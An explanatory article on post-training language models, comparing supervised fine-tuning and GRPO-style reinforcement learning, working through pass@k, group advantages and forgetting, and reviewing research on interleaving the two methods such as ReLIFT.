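# Interleaving supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning to teach a language model new tasks and keep old ones

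## What do supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each do to a language model?

A large language model acquires most of its abilities by learning to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further for particular purposes, such as solving mathematics problems or writing working code. Two methods dominate this second phase, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce worked solutions written by a person or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own solutions, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers who use both usually run a full stage of SFT and then a full stage of RL. Since 2025, several research groups have alternated between the two within a single run, hoping to teach a model new tasks while preserving its ability to do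 old ones. The case for alternating starts from a difference in what each method can learn from.

### A distribution over answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\times\cdots\times\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

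Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model, which the RL literature calls a policy. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this view to compare SFT and RL in their survey of the field, *Large Language Model Post-Training*. Both methods move probability from some answers to others, and they differ first in where the answers come from.

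The model spreads its probability over many answers, so asking it the same question eight times can produce eight different solutions, some right and some wrong. The share that are right is the model's pass rate on that question, written $p$ below. Pass rates vary widely between questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three short programming problems on which its model, Codex, had pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Whether Codex solves the last of these depends partly on how many tries it gets.

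A second measure, pass@k, makes the number of tries explicit. It is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, which for a single question with pass rate $p$ is $1-(1-p)^k$. The hardest of the three Codex problems has a pass@1 of half a percent and a pass@100 of about 39%. Across the whole test of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. Nobody knows the true $p$, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result, so Chen and colleagues draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

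$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ include a correct one. With one correct answer in eight, this gives a pass@4 of 0.50, where the naive formula gives 0.41.

How much extra samples help depends on how varied they are. Entropy measures the variety. At one position it is

$$H_t=-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid x,y_{<t})$$

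where the sum runs over every candidate token $a$. Four equally likely candidates give an entropy of 1.39; one candidate at 97% and three at 1% each give 0.17. Averaging over positions, answers and questions, as in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), yields one figure for the whole model. A model with very low entropy writes nearly the same answer every time, and its pass@100 is then not much better than its pass@1.

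### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT takes a question and a demonstration, meaning a worked solution from outside the model, and raises the probability of that exact text. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|}\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,\,y^*_{<t})$$

where $y^*$ is the demonstration and $|y^*|$ its length in tokens. A demonstration token that the model already expected with probability 0.99 adds 0.01 to the sum. One it expected with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. The gradient of the loss gives the small change to the parameters that lowers it fastest, and each training step makes that change.

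This formula doesn't measure correctness, so the model learns as strongly from a wrong demonstration as from a right one, and it gets no credit for a correct solution in its own words. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT to behaviour cloning, an older technique in which a machine learns by copying an expert. SFT inherits that technique's best-known weakness. During training, the model makes every prediction from a passage that the expert wrote, but in use it has to continue its own passages, including ones with slips that no expert would have made, and the errors can compound.

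### Reinforcement learning with a checkable answer

RL needs a score instead of a text to copy. The objective in *Select and Improve* (2026) is the sum of the expected scores over the training questions. If the score $R(x,y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, maximising this sum is the same as maximising the average pass rate. How the model words its solution does not affect the objective.

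For mathematics and code, a short program can supply the score by comparing final answers or running tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly published models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for using such a program in place of the learned reward model of earlier work. Simple checkers can misjudge answers in complicated forms, so developers sometimes change the problems. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used a language model to rewrite a problem with an answer like $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$ so that it asked for $a+b+c$, because a program can compare integers without mistakes.

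A rollout is a complete answer that the model samples during RL. Rollouts are on-policy data because they come from the current model. Demonstrations are off-policy data, which is text from any other source. Zhao and colleagues also count answers from an earlier version of the same model as off-policy, so by their definition a stored rollout becomes off-policy as training continues.

The most common algorithm for this kind of RL is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which became the default, according to Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model. For each question GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts, $y_1$ to $y_G$, and turns their rewards $R_1$ to $R_G$ into advantages:

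$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. A rollout that beats its group's average has a positive advantage, and one that falls short has a negative one. PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, trained a second network to predict how well the model would do on each question; GRPO uses the group's own average and dispenses with the network.

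The advantages then enter the objective, which training maximises:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\le G}\ \sum_{t\le |y_i|}\frac{m_{i,t}}{G\,|y_i|}\Big]$$

where token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes

$$m_{i,t}=\min\big\{A_i\,\rho_{i,t},\ A_i\,\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\big\}-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over questions and sampled groups, and $|y_i|$ is the length of rollout $i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the current model gives token $t$ of rollout $i$, divided by the probability the model gave it when it sampled the rollout. The formula includes this ratio because training usually reuses each batch of rollouts for several updates (sixteen in *DAPO*), and after the first update the rollouts come from a slightly outdated model.

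The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ so that no single batch can change the model too much. This restricts rare tokens more than common ones. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a good token that started at probability 0.01 stops gaining once it reaches 0.012, while one that started at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. The ByteDance group raised the upper limit to 1.28 for this reason, after they saw entropy fall quickly in early runs and the answers in some groups become nearly identical.

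The last term is a penalty with weight $\beta$ on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it depends on their order. It is 0.51 from an even split between two answers to a 90/10 split, and 0.37 in the other direction. In GRPO, the penalty discourages the model from diverging from a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model before RL. *DAPO* omits this penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway.

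On the first update after sampling, every ratio equals 1, and without the penalty GRPO looks much like SFT. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares the two losses and identifies two differences. GRPO trains on text the model itself generated, and unlike SFT, it gives some of that text a negative weight, which makes bad answers less likely. RL is also less precise about which tokens it reinforces. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a correct answer that includes a useless detour reinforces the detour as well.

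### Eight attempts at one question

Suppose the model tries a question eight times and succeeds once. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1\times 7}/8\approx 0.331$. The correct rollout gets an advantage of $(1-0.125)/0.331\approx +2.65$, and each wrong one gets $(0-0.125)/0.331\approx -0.38$. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the upward push on the correct rollout equals the combined downward push on the seven wrong ones.

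Two differences in convention hardly matter. Some implementations compute the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight, which changes the figures to +2.47 and −0.35. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate. *DAPO* scores a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, but the figures stay the same because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel any shift or rescaling of the rewards.

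If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. The advantages are also 0 if all eight succeed, because every reward then equals the mean of 1. (The standard deviation is 0 too, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026).) Either way, the rewards contribute nothing to the update. An objective with the KL penalty still has a gradient, but it only pulls the model back toward the reference copy, and *VeriGate* warns that on hard questions this can amount to unlearning.

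Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that when a group has both correct and wrong rollouts, the first GRPO update for that question equals $\sigma$ times the average gradient over the correct rollouts minus the average gradient over the wrong ones. Here $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ is the standard deviation of the rewards when $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct. So the standard deviation, which normalises the advantage, also sets the strength of the update. It is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for one success or one failure in eight, and zero for a unanimous group.

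If each of the eight attempts in a group succeeds independently with probability $p$, all eight succeed with probability $p^8$ and all eight fail with probability $(1-p)^8$. The group therefore contains both successes and failures with probability $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$.

| Pass rate $p$ | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 92% | under 0.1% | 8% |
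| 0.125 | 34% | under 0.1% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 0.95 | under 0.1% | 66% | 34% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

During RL, a model thus learns a lot from questions it gets right about half the time, little from those it has nearly mastered, and almost nothing from those it nearly always fails. At a pass rate of zero it learns nothing, however many rollouts the developer samples. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls this region the dead zone, and it can be large. On that paper's set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO reached a correct answer within sixteen tries on only about 35%.

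Many problems in ordinary training data also yield no update. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 tries. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would yield no update on a given pass. With groups of 64, the share would be 17%. By this estimate, 11% would yield no update at any group size, because Llama had solved them either every time (7.2%) or never (4.0%). These figures are for one fixed model, and the share changes as training proceeds. In the *DAPO* run, the share of questions with all answers correct kept rising, which left fewer and fewer useful questions in each batch.

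*DAPO* addresses this by discarding unanimous groups and sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. Adding this step to the other changes raised the model's score on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school students, from 42 to 50. The step makes better use of each update, but the model learns nothing about the discarded questions. Continuing to sample a hard question can also take many attempts. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number needed to get both a success and a failure as $1/(p(1-p))-1$, where $p$ is the pass rate. That comes to 3 attempts at a pass rate of 0.5, about 10 at 0.1 and about 100 at 0.01.

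Average accuracy is a poor guide to how often RL gets a mixed group, one with both right and wrong answers to the same question. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each question, while another always solves half the questions and always fails the rest. Their average accuracy is the same, but with eight answers per question, the first produces a mixed group 99% of the time and the second never does. Differences between real models are smaller. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, fine-tuned one model on varied solutions and another on similar ones, then sampled eight answers to each of 64 mathematics questions. The first model produced mixed groups on 54.7% of questions and the second on 46.9%, although the first had slightly lower accuracy.

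A model can fail a question eight times even when its true pass rate is above zero. If the pass rate is 0.1, this happens 43% of the time. Any rule that sorts questions by eight attempts will therefore group some questions that RL could have handled, given more attempts, with those it cannot.

### What a demonstration supplies, and its price

SFT provides a gradient even when the model always fails at a task, because its loss doesn't depend on the model succeeding. A language model gives every token some positive probability, so the logarithm in the SFT loss is always finite and always has a gradient. The gradient is largest where the model is most wrong. The network computes a raw score for each candidate token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The size of the gradient on the score of the demonstration's next token is one minus that token's current probability, so it is 0.999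 if the model gave the token a probability of 0.001, and 0.01 if the model gave it 0.99.

Because the SFT loss is computed token by token, a model can learn from text it would almost never sample itself. Suppose a demonstration has 200 tokens, and the model would have chosen each with probability one half. The chance of sampling the whole text is $2^{-200}$, or about $6\times10^{-61}$, so RL would in practice never find it. The SFT loss on the same text is only 0.69 per token, and the model can learn from all 200 positions at once.

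Jiang and colleagues describe an identity in which the SFT gradient equals the gradient of an on-policy RL run. In that run, an output earns a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ if it matches the demonstration word for word, and zero otherwise. Because the reward grows as the demonstration becomes less likely, SFT can teach the model material that it would never find by sampling. This weighting is also a reason to expect problems, since the largest corrections go to the text the model is least likely to produce.

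A demonstration contains its author's phrasing, length and layout as well as the solution to a problem, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy all of it. Because all the model's abilities share the same parameters, the resulting changes can disturb unrelated behaviour. On-policy RL disturbs such behaviour less, because it can only reweight answers that the model was already fairly likely to give.

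Shenfeld and colleagues measured the effect on a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct. They trained copies of it with SFT and with GRPO on the same questions, without a KL penalty, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. The RL copies improved at the new task with little change in their scores on those benchmarks. The SFT copies made similar gains but scored clearly worse on the benchmarks, with the largest losses when the new task was mathematics. The KL divergence between the original model and the trained one, measured on the new task's questions, predicted the amount of forgetting fairly well; a fitted curve accounted for 71% of the variation among the language-model runs. The relation looks weaker in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), where the correlation between the same two quantities was 0.52 and a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting. Results in both papers suggest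 that the source of the training text is a large part of why SFT causes forgetting. Models trained with SFT on answers written by an RL-trained model forgot less than models trained with ordinary SFT.

### The idea of interleaving

These properties suggest a way to combine the two methods. RL runs for most of the training, since it improves the model on questions it sometimes gets right and does little damage. When every rollout for a question fails, the trainer sets the question aside, obtains a demonstration for it, and occasionally takes an SFT step on the questions collected this way. Once the model gets a few rollouts right on such a question, its groups contain both successes and failures, and RL can take over. ReLIFT, proposed by Ma and colleagues, roughly follows this plan.

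The arithmetic above makes the plan plausible but leaves most practical questions open. The plan assumes that RL can't make progress on the questions the model fails, and researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model to solve what it could not solve before. It also assumes that a little SFT is enough to make a hard problem solvable, when the model might only learn to imitate the form of a solution. SFT steps could also harm tasks the model had mastered. RL might repair this damage for questions in the training set, because a pass rate that falls below 1 produces mixed groups again, which RL can learn from, but this would not protect abilities outside the training set. The developer also has to decide how often to switch, how long to keep old examples, and how much weight to give hard questions relative to easy ones. With enough good demonstrations, a developer could simply run all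 the SFT first and then all the RL, so alternating is only worthwhile if it works better than that.

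## Do the two methods really improve different tasks?

Interleaving assumes that RL improves the model on questions it sometimes gets right, while SFT teaches it to solve those it always gets wrong. Ma and colleagues looked for this pattern before they built ReLIFT. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, one with SFT and the other with RL. Both copies trained for 120 steps on the same 8,000 problems. DeepSeek-R1 generated the demonstrations for the SFT copy.

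To measure difficulty, the researchers had the original model answer each of 1,000 validation questions eight times. They called a question easy if the model got six to eight answers right, medium for three to five, hard for one or two, and hardest for none. They then tested both copies on these questions every 30 training steps.

RL raised accuracy at all four levels and beat SFT on the easy and medium questions, but SFT beat RL on the hardest. The researchers also tracked how individual questions changed level after training. SFT moved more of the hardest questions to an easier level than RL did, but it also moved some easy and medium questions to a harder level, including some that the original model had answered correctly. RL mostly kept or improved the model's accuracy on easy and medium questions.

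The SFT copy also wrote longer answers than the RL copy at every difficulty level, imitating R1's long solutions. The RL copy's answers started short and grew during training on medium and hard questions, but not on the hardest. Ma and colleagues interpret that lack of growth as a sign that the model had stopped exploring. Length can also affect scores. In the paper's main runs, which capped answers at 8,192 tokens, the SFT model averaged 7,344 tokens on AIME 2024 and the RL model averaged 3,287. Because the SFT model's average was so close to the cap, many of its answers were probably cut off before reaching a result.

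### How much eight attempts reveal

Eight failures don't mean that a question's pass rate is zero. A question with a true pass rate of 5% lands in the "hardest" group about 66% of the time, so a gain in that group doesn't prove that the model learned to do something it could never do before.

Another problem with sorting by a noisy score is regression to the mean. The hardest group includes questions on which the model was merely unlucky, so the group's score would rise on a second test even without training. The easy group's score would fall because it includes some lucky successes. The table shows the size of the effect for an untrained model whose true pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

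| Level | Score when sorted | Expected score on a second test | Questions that change level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.5% | 80% | 25% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 47% |
| Hard | 19% | 25% | 53% |
| Hardest | 0% | 10% | 47% |

Real pass rates are closer to 0 and 1 than an even spread would be. In the Big-Math data, 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong, compared with 22% if pass rates were evenly spread. The shifts at both ends are therefore smaller, but some of the hardest questions that moved up after training, and some of the easy ones that SFT seemed to lose, would have moved even without training.

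The comparison between the two copies still holds, because both answered the same sorted questions and the drift affects them alike. RL's gain on the easy questions is also convincing, since the drift lowers scores there. Its gain on the hardest questions is less convincing, since the drift raises scores there. The researchers could have removed the drift by sorting the questions with one set of eight answers and measuring the starting accuracy with another.

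The paper's benchmark results, which come from longer runs on a larger set of 46,000 problems, show the same pattern and don't depend on the sorting. SFT beat RL by 8.0 points on AIME 2025, 5.8 on AIME 2024 and 4.0 on OlympiadBench, the three mathematics tests where the original model had done worst. RL beat SFT by 2.3 points on AMC and 0.9 on MATH-500, the two tests where the original model had done best, though these margins are small.

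### Two unequal runs

The SFT and RL runs differed in the amount of training data as well as the loss function. At 64 demonstrations per step, the SFT copy trained on 7,680 solutions, a little less than one pass through the data. The RL copy sampled eight answers to each of 128 questions per step, so it trained on about 123,000 rollouts and used each question about twice. RL might have done better on the hardest questions with more time, because a model with a 5% pass rate on a question has only a 56% chance of answering it correctly at least once in sixteen attempts.

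In the experiment that motivated ReLIFT, the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, was fifty times higher for SFT than for RL. Those large changes may have caused some of the harm to performance on easy questions. ReLIFT uses the lower rate for both, so its SFT is much gentler than the SFT tested in that experiment.

Bugs in the training software may also have weakened the SFT copy. Ma and colleagues trained it in LLaMA-Factory, one of several frameworks in which Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found such bugs, as reported in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*. Ma and colleagues have not released their training configuration, so outsiders can't tell how much the bugs affected this run. This uncertainty matters most for the claim that RL is better on easier questions, because a bug-free SFT run by Limozin and colleagues on the same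 46,000 problems outscored Ma's RL model on all five mathematics tests.

### Fewer routes or more

In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) counted the distinct ways that models approach a problem. They sampled 256 answers per problem from a base model and from versions of it trained with RL, with SFT, and with SFT followed by RL. They grouped answers whose text overlapped heavily, then counted the groups among the correct answers and among the wrong ones. On competition mathematics, RL sharply reduced the number of groups among the wrong answers and also reduced the number among the correct ones. SFT added groups of correct answers but left the groups of wrong answers in place. They saw the same pattern on programming problems.

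RL and SFT also had opposite effects on the mix of steps within answers. The researchers split every answer into sentences, sorted the sentences into 2,000 clusters by meaning, and ranked the clusters by how often a model's answers passed through them. The frequencies fell roughly exponentially with rank. RL made this decline about 2.5 times steeper, so most steps were of a few kinds. SFT cut the rate of decline to about a third, so the steps were spread over many kinds.

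These results fit the proposed division of labour. If SFT adds correct routes, RL can then reinforce them and remove the wrong ones. But the comparison used finished models from different developers, and Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for the training data. When they fine-tuned the smallest model themselves on a small public dataset with one solution per problem, they found the same pattern. Their measure can also put two answers that use the same method in different groups because they are worded differently. The researchers present the results as an explanation of why SFT followed by RL works, and the results give no reason to prefer alternating the two.

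### Images and documents

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, repeated the difficulty comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They trained one copy with SFT and another with RL on the same 34,000 questions, and sorted the test questions into five levels by how well the original model did in sixteen attempts at each. SFT lowered accuracy at the easiest level, helped more as the questions got harder, and overtook RL at the hardest level or two. RL's gains were steadier across all the levels. These results are good independent support for the pattern in mathematics, although the SFT copy was again trained in LLaMA-Factory.

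Across whole benchmarks, RL's steadier gains counted for more:

| Benchmark | Original model | SFT | RL | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 26.1 | 29.7 | 29.0 | 29.2 |
| MathVerse | 42.3 | 47.2 | 52.1 | 48.7 |
| MathVista | 66.4 | 65.6 | 72.6 | 71.8 |
| MMMU | 53.5 | 53.6 | 55.1 | 54.1 |
| MMStar | 63.2 | 60.8 | 66.5 | 64.3 |
| Average | 50.3 | 51.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

SFT outperformed RL only on MathVision, where the original model had scored lowest. Many questions in the other benchmarks test perception more than long reasoning, and the SFT model overthought them. Its answers were on average more than ten times as long as the original model's. On MathVision, the SFT model wrote "wait" 249,091 times and the RL model never used it.

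The last column shows the results of interleaving the two methods. The researchers used almost the same rule as ReLIFT, applying the SFT loss only to questions with a pass rate of zero and the RL loss to the rest. On every benchmark, the result was between those of SFT alone and RL alone. When they applied the SFT loss to all questions, it dominated the training, and the rewards grew more slowly or fell.

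Other combinations didn't beat RL either. SFT followed by RL averaged 51.4, no better than SFT alone. Starting the model off with part of a demonstration, and shortening that part during training, reached 54.9. Fine-tuning on a mixture of RL-generated answers and long demonstrations reached 54.0, and averaging the parameters of the SFT and RL models reached 54.3. So even when the two methods have different strengths, a combined model may not get the benefit of both.

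Document parsing is harder to fit into the proposed division. *Dissecting Post-Training*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers models that convert PDF pages into formatted text. SFT barely changed their performance, especially on complex tables and formulas, while RL improved it substantially. According to the researchers, SFT mostly taught the predictable parts of each answer, such as the markup that lays out a table, but the contents of the cells remained unreliable. RL did better on the contents because its reward depended on the accuracy of the finished document. The SFT loss averages over tokens, so one wrong digit in a long table barely changes it, even though the reader may need that digit.

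The researchers then combined the methods, teaching structure first and then using rewards to refine the content. They report large improvements in text, formulas, tables and reading order. The two methods complemented each other here, but it was RL that improved the harder part of the task.

### When the teacher is the limit

Difficulty may be the wrong way to sort tasks, or at least not the only way. *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* (Kolekar, Genc and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon project to train GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, as an assistant for advertisers. The assistant calls the company's software and analyses the output to answer questions such as why a campaign's returns have dropped. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's demonstrations and then applied RL. Looking back at the results, they saw three patterns and named them after what the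 training seemed to do.

| Pattern | Original model | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (two skills) | 91.4 | 95.6 | 95.4 |
| Lift (two skills) | 86.5 | 87.2 | 89.1 |
| Discovery (one skill) | 83.2 | 84.0 | 95.5 |

The skill in the last row was sharing useful insights without disclosing non-public information. The teacher model scored only 84.5 on it, which limited what its demonstrations could teach, and SFT stopped just below that level. RL went well past it because the reward gave a higher score to a better answer when the model happened to write one. In a separate audit, human experts found leaks in 11.8% of answers to ordinary prompts after SFT and 2.9% after RL. The share of informative answers barely changed (86.2% and 85.7%), so the model hadn't simply learned to be vague.

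On this skill, RL rather than SFT taught the model the new behaviour, which reverses their usual roles. RL still seemed to need SFT first. Kolekar and colleagues report that RL on the original model did not meet their release criteria within 25,000 GPU-hours, because nearly all of the model's attempts at the task failed. That is hard to reconcile with the original model's test scores, which are above 80 in all three rows, unless the training reward was much stricter than the test.

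The researchers turned the three patterns into a rule that a developer can apply before RL. It uses two measurements: how often the teacher's answers pass quality checks, and how much the best of eight sampled answers beats the average of the eight. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a question has pass rate $p$, the expected gap between best and average is

$$1-(1-p)^8-p$$

The gap is zero when the model always fails or always succeeds, and above 0.10 for pass rates between about 1.5% and 90%. Under the rule, the developers use SFT alone when the teacher passes at least 80% of the time and the gap is below 0.10. They use SFT followed by RL when the teacher's pass rate and the gap are both high, and extra RL when the teacher is weak but the gap is large. If the pass rate and the gap are both low, neither method has much useful signal to train on, so the developers improve the training environment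 instead.

The rule correctly predicted how training would go for 15 of 18 later features. These trials were less controlled than the original experiment, where the evidence for the "discovery" pattern comes from a single skill. Choosing skills selectively also did better in a direct comparison. RL that skipped the imitation skills and concentrated on the discovery skill beat Amazon's existing model by an average of 3.57 points, while RL on all the skills beat it by 1.62 points. The selective version also used 43% less RL compute.

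### Is it the loss or the data?

In most of these comparisons, SFT differs from RL both in its loss and in the text it learns from, which is usually written by a stronger model. The choice of text alone matters a great deal. Chen, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their image model on the same 1,000 written questions, once with solutions from Google's Gemini and once with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The average score was 50.3 before training, 48.7 after training on Gemini's solutions, and 52.5 after training on R1's.

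Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tried to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics questions, then fine-tuned fresh copies of the original model on the same questions with answers from various sources. SFT did about as well as RL on mathematics, but the two differed on twelve benchmarks of general reasoning, where RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per question reached only 34.9 when the answers came from Qwen3-14B, a larger model. It reached 38.7 with answers from the RL-trained model, and 40.1 with a mixture of 70% from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B.

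Much of the remaining gap came from the amount of data, since RL had sampled eight answers per question and SFT had trained on one. With as many answers as RL had used, about 138,000, SFT scored 43.7 on answers from the RL-trained model and 44.4 on a mixture with 10% from Qwen3-14B. Both scores tie with RL's 43.8, given standard errors of about 0.4 on each score and no repeated training runs. The best mixture also tied with RL on a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, at 42.6 against 42.5.

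Hou and colleagues attribute the improvement to variety in the answers. More computation alone does not explain it, because repeating a smaller set of answers for the same number of updates worked less well. They had a language model label the solution methods in the answers, and found that larger datasets covered more of the rare methods. When they removed the rare methods from the training data, the fine-tuned model used those methods in 40 correct answers on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, compared with 108 when the data included them. About 98,000 of the 138,000 answers were wrong, but including them helped, possibly because a solution that reaches a wrong answer can still contain many good steps.

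Some of RL's apparent advantage in general reasoning may come from better answer formatting. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options per question, so guessing should score around 10%, but the model trained on single Qwen3-14B answers scored 1.1%. This suggests that it often failed to give an answer in a form the scorer could recognise. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for about 70% of the gap between this model's general-reasoning average and the RL-trained model's.

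Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that the SFT loss doesn't by itself prevent a model from generalising as well as one trained with RL. It doesn't make RL unnecessary, because the best training data came mostly from a model that had already been through RL. Hou and colleagues also didn't sort their results by difficulty, so the experiment leaves open whether SFT's lead on the hardest questions in the earlier experiments came more from R1's solutions than from the loss.

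*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes RL's better generalisation to data, specifically to which questions it learns from. RL learns mostly from questions of medium difficulty, while ordinary SFT learns from every question. On this view, a developer could get much of RL's benefit by choosing the SFT questions better.

This is a potential problem for interleaving, which uses SFT on exactly the questions that RL filters out. Hou and colleagues found some evidence of the same problem. When they left out the questions that the model had never solved during RL, SFT did better on general reasoning and about as well on mathematics, despite having fewer examples. They suggest that forcing a model to learn from questions that are too hard for it can hurt its performance elsewhere. ReLIFT doesn't seem to have had this problem in its own tests, where it scored 53.9 on MMLU-Pro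 against 46.3 for RL alone. But it used only about 8,600 demonstrations and took much smaller SFT steps than the experiment that inspired it.

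## Can reinforcement learning teach a model to solve what it could not solve before?

If RL can help with the questions a model always fails, the demonstrations in a method like ReLIFT may be unnecessary. A developer could instead train for longer or design better rewards, and avoid some of the forgetting from SFT. Most of the dispute is about two possible effects of RL, sharpening and expansion. Sharpening raises pass@1 but not pass@k at large $k$, so the model becomes more reliable on questions it could already solve with enough tries. Expansion raises both, so the model also solves questions it previously couldn't solve in the same number of tries.

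### The curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented the best-known evidence for sharpening. They compared RL-trained models with the same models before RL, called base models. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, to which other groups had applied RL after pre-training, without SFT. For code and questions about images, the starting models had already had some fine-tuning, because RL on raw models tends to be unstable for these tasks.

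The researchers measured pass@k with between 128 and 1,024 answers per question, depending on the benchmark. The RL models did better with one answer per question, but the base models overtook them as the number of answers grew into the tens and hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model solved about nine percentage points more questions than its RL-trained version with 128 answers per question. The results for code and images followed the same pattern.

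A base model can overtake its RL-trained version at large k because pass@k counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is correct. A pass rate of 1% per attempt gives a pass@256 of $1-0.99^{256}$, or about 92%. Suppose a base model has a 1% pass rate on every question in a test, and RL raises the rate to 50% on four fifths of the questions and lowers it to zero on the rest. Average pass@1 then rises from 1% to 40%, while pass@256 falls from about 92% to about 80%.

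| Samples per question | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40% |
| 8 | 8% | 80% |
| 64 | 47% | 80% |
| 256 | 92% | 80% |
| 1,024 | over 99.9% | 80% |

The curves cross at about 160 samples. With one sample per question, the trained model is forty times better, but it can no longer solve a fifth of the questions at all. Whenever the curves cross, the pass rate must have fallen on some questions, because raising the pass rate on a question raises its pass@k for every $k$.

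The lists of solved questions fit this explanation. Of the 30 AIME 2024 questions, the 7B base model solved 23 and the RL model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about fifty programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model could have generated the RL model's solutions. They measured the solutions' perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average SFT loss per token, so it is low for text to which the model assigns high probability. The RL model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the more probable of the base model's own solutions. Yue and colleagues checked only two AIME questions, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

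SFT on a stronger model's solutions, often called distillation, had a different effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved many more problems than the original model at every number of samples. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning and that current RL does not. Interleaving relies on this difference, but the comparison is imperfect because the distilled model and the RL model were trained on different questions.

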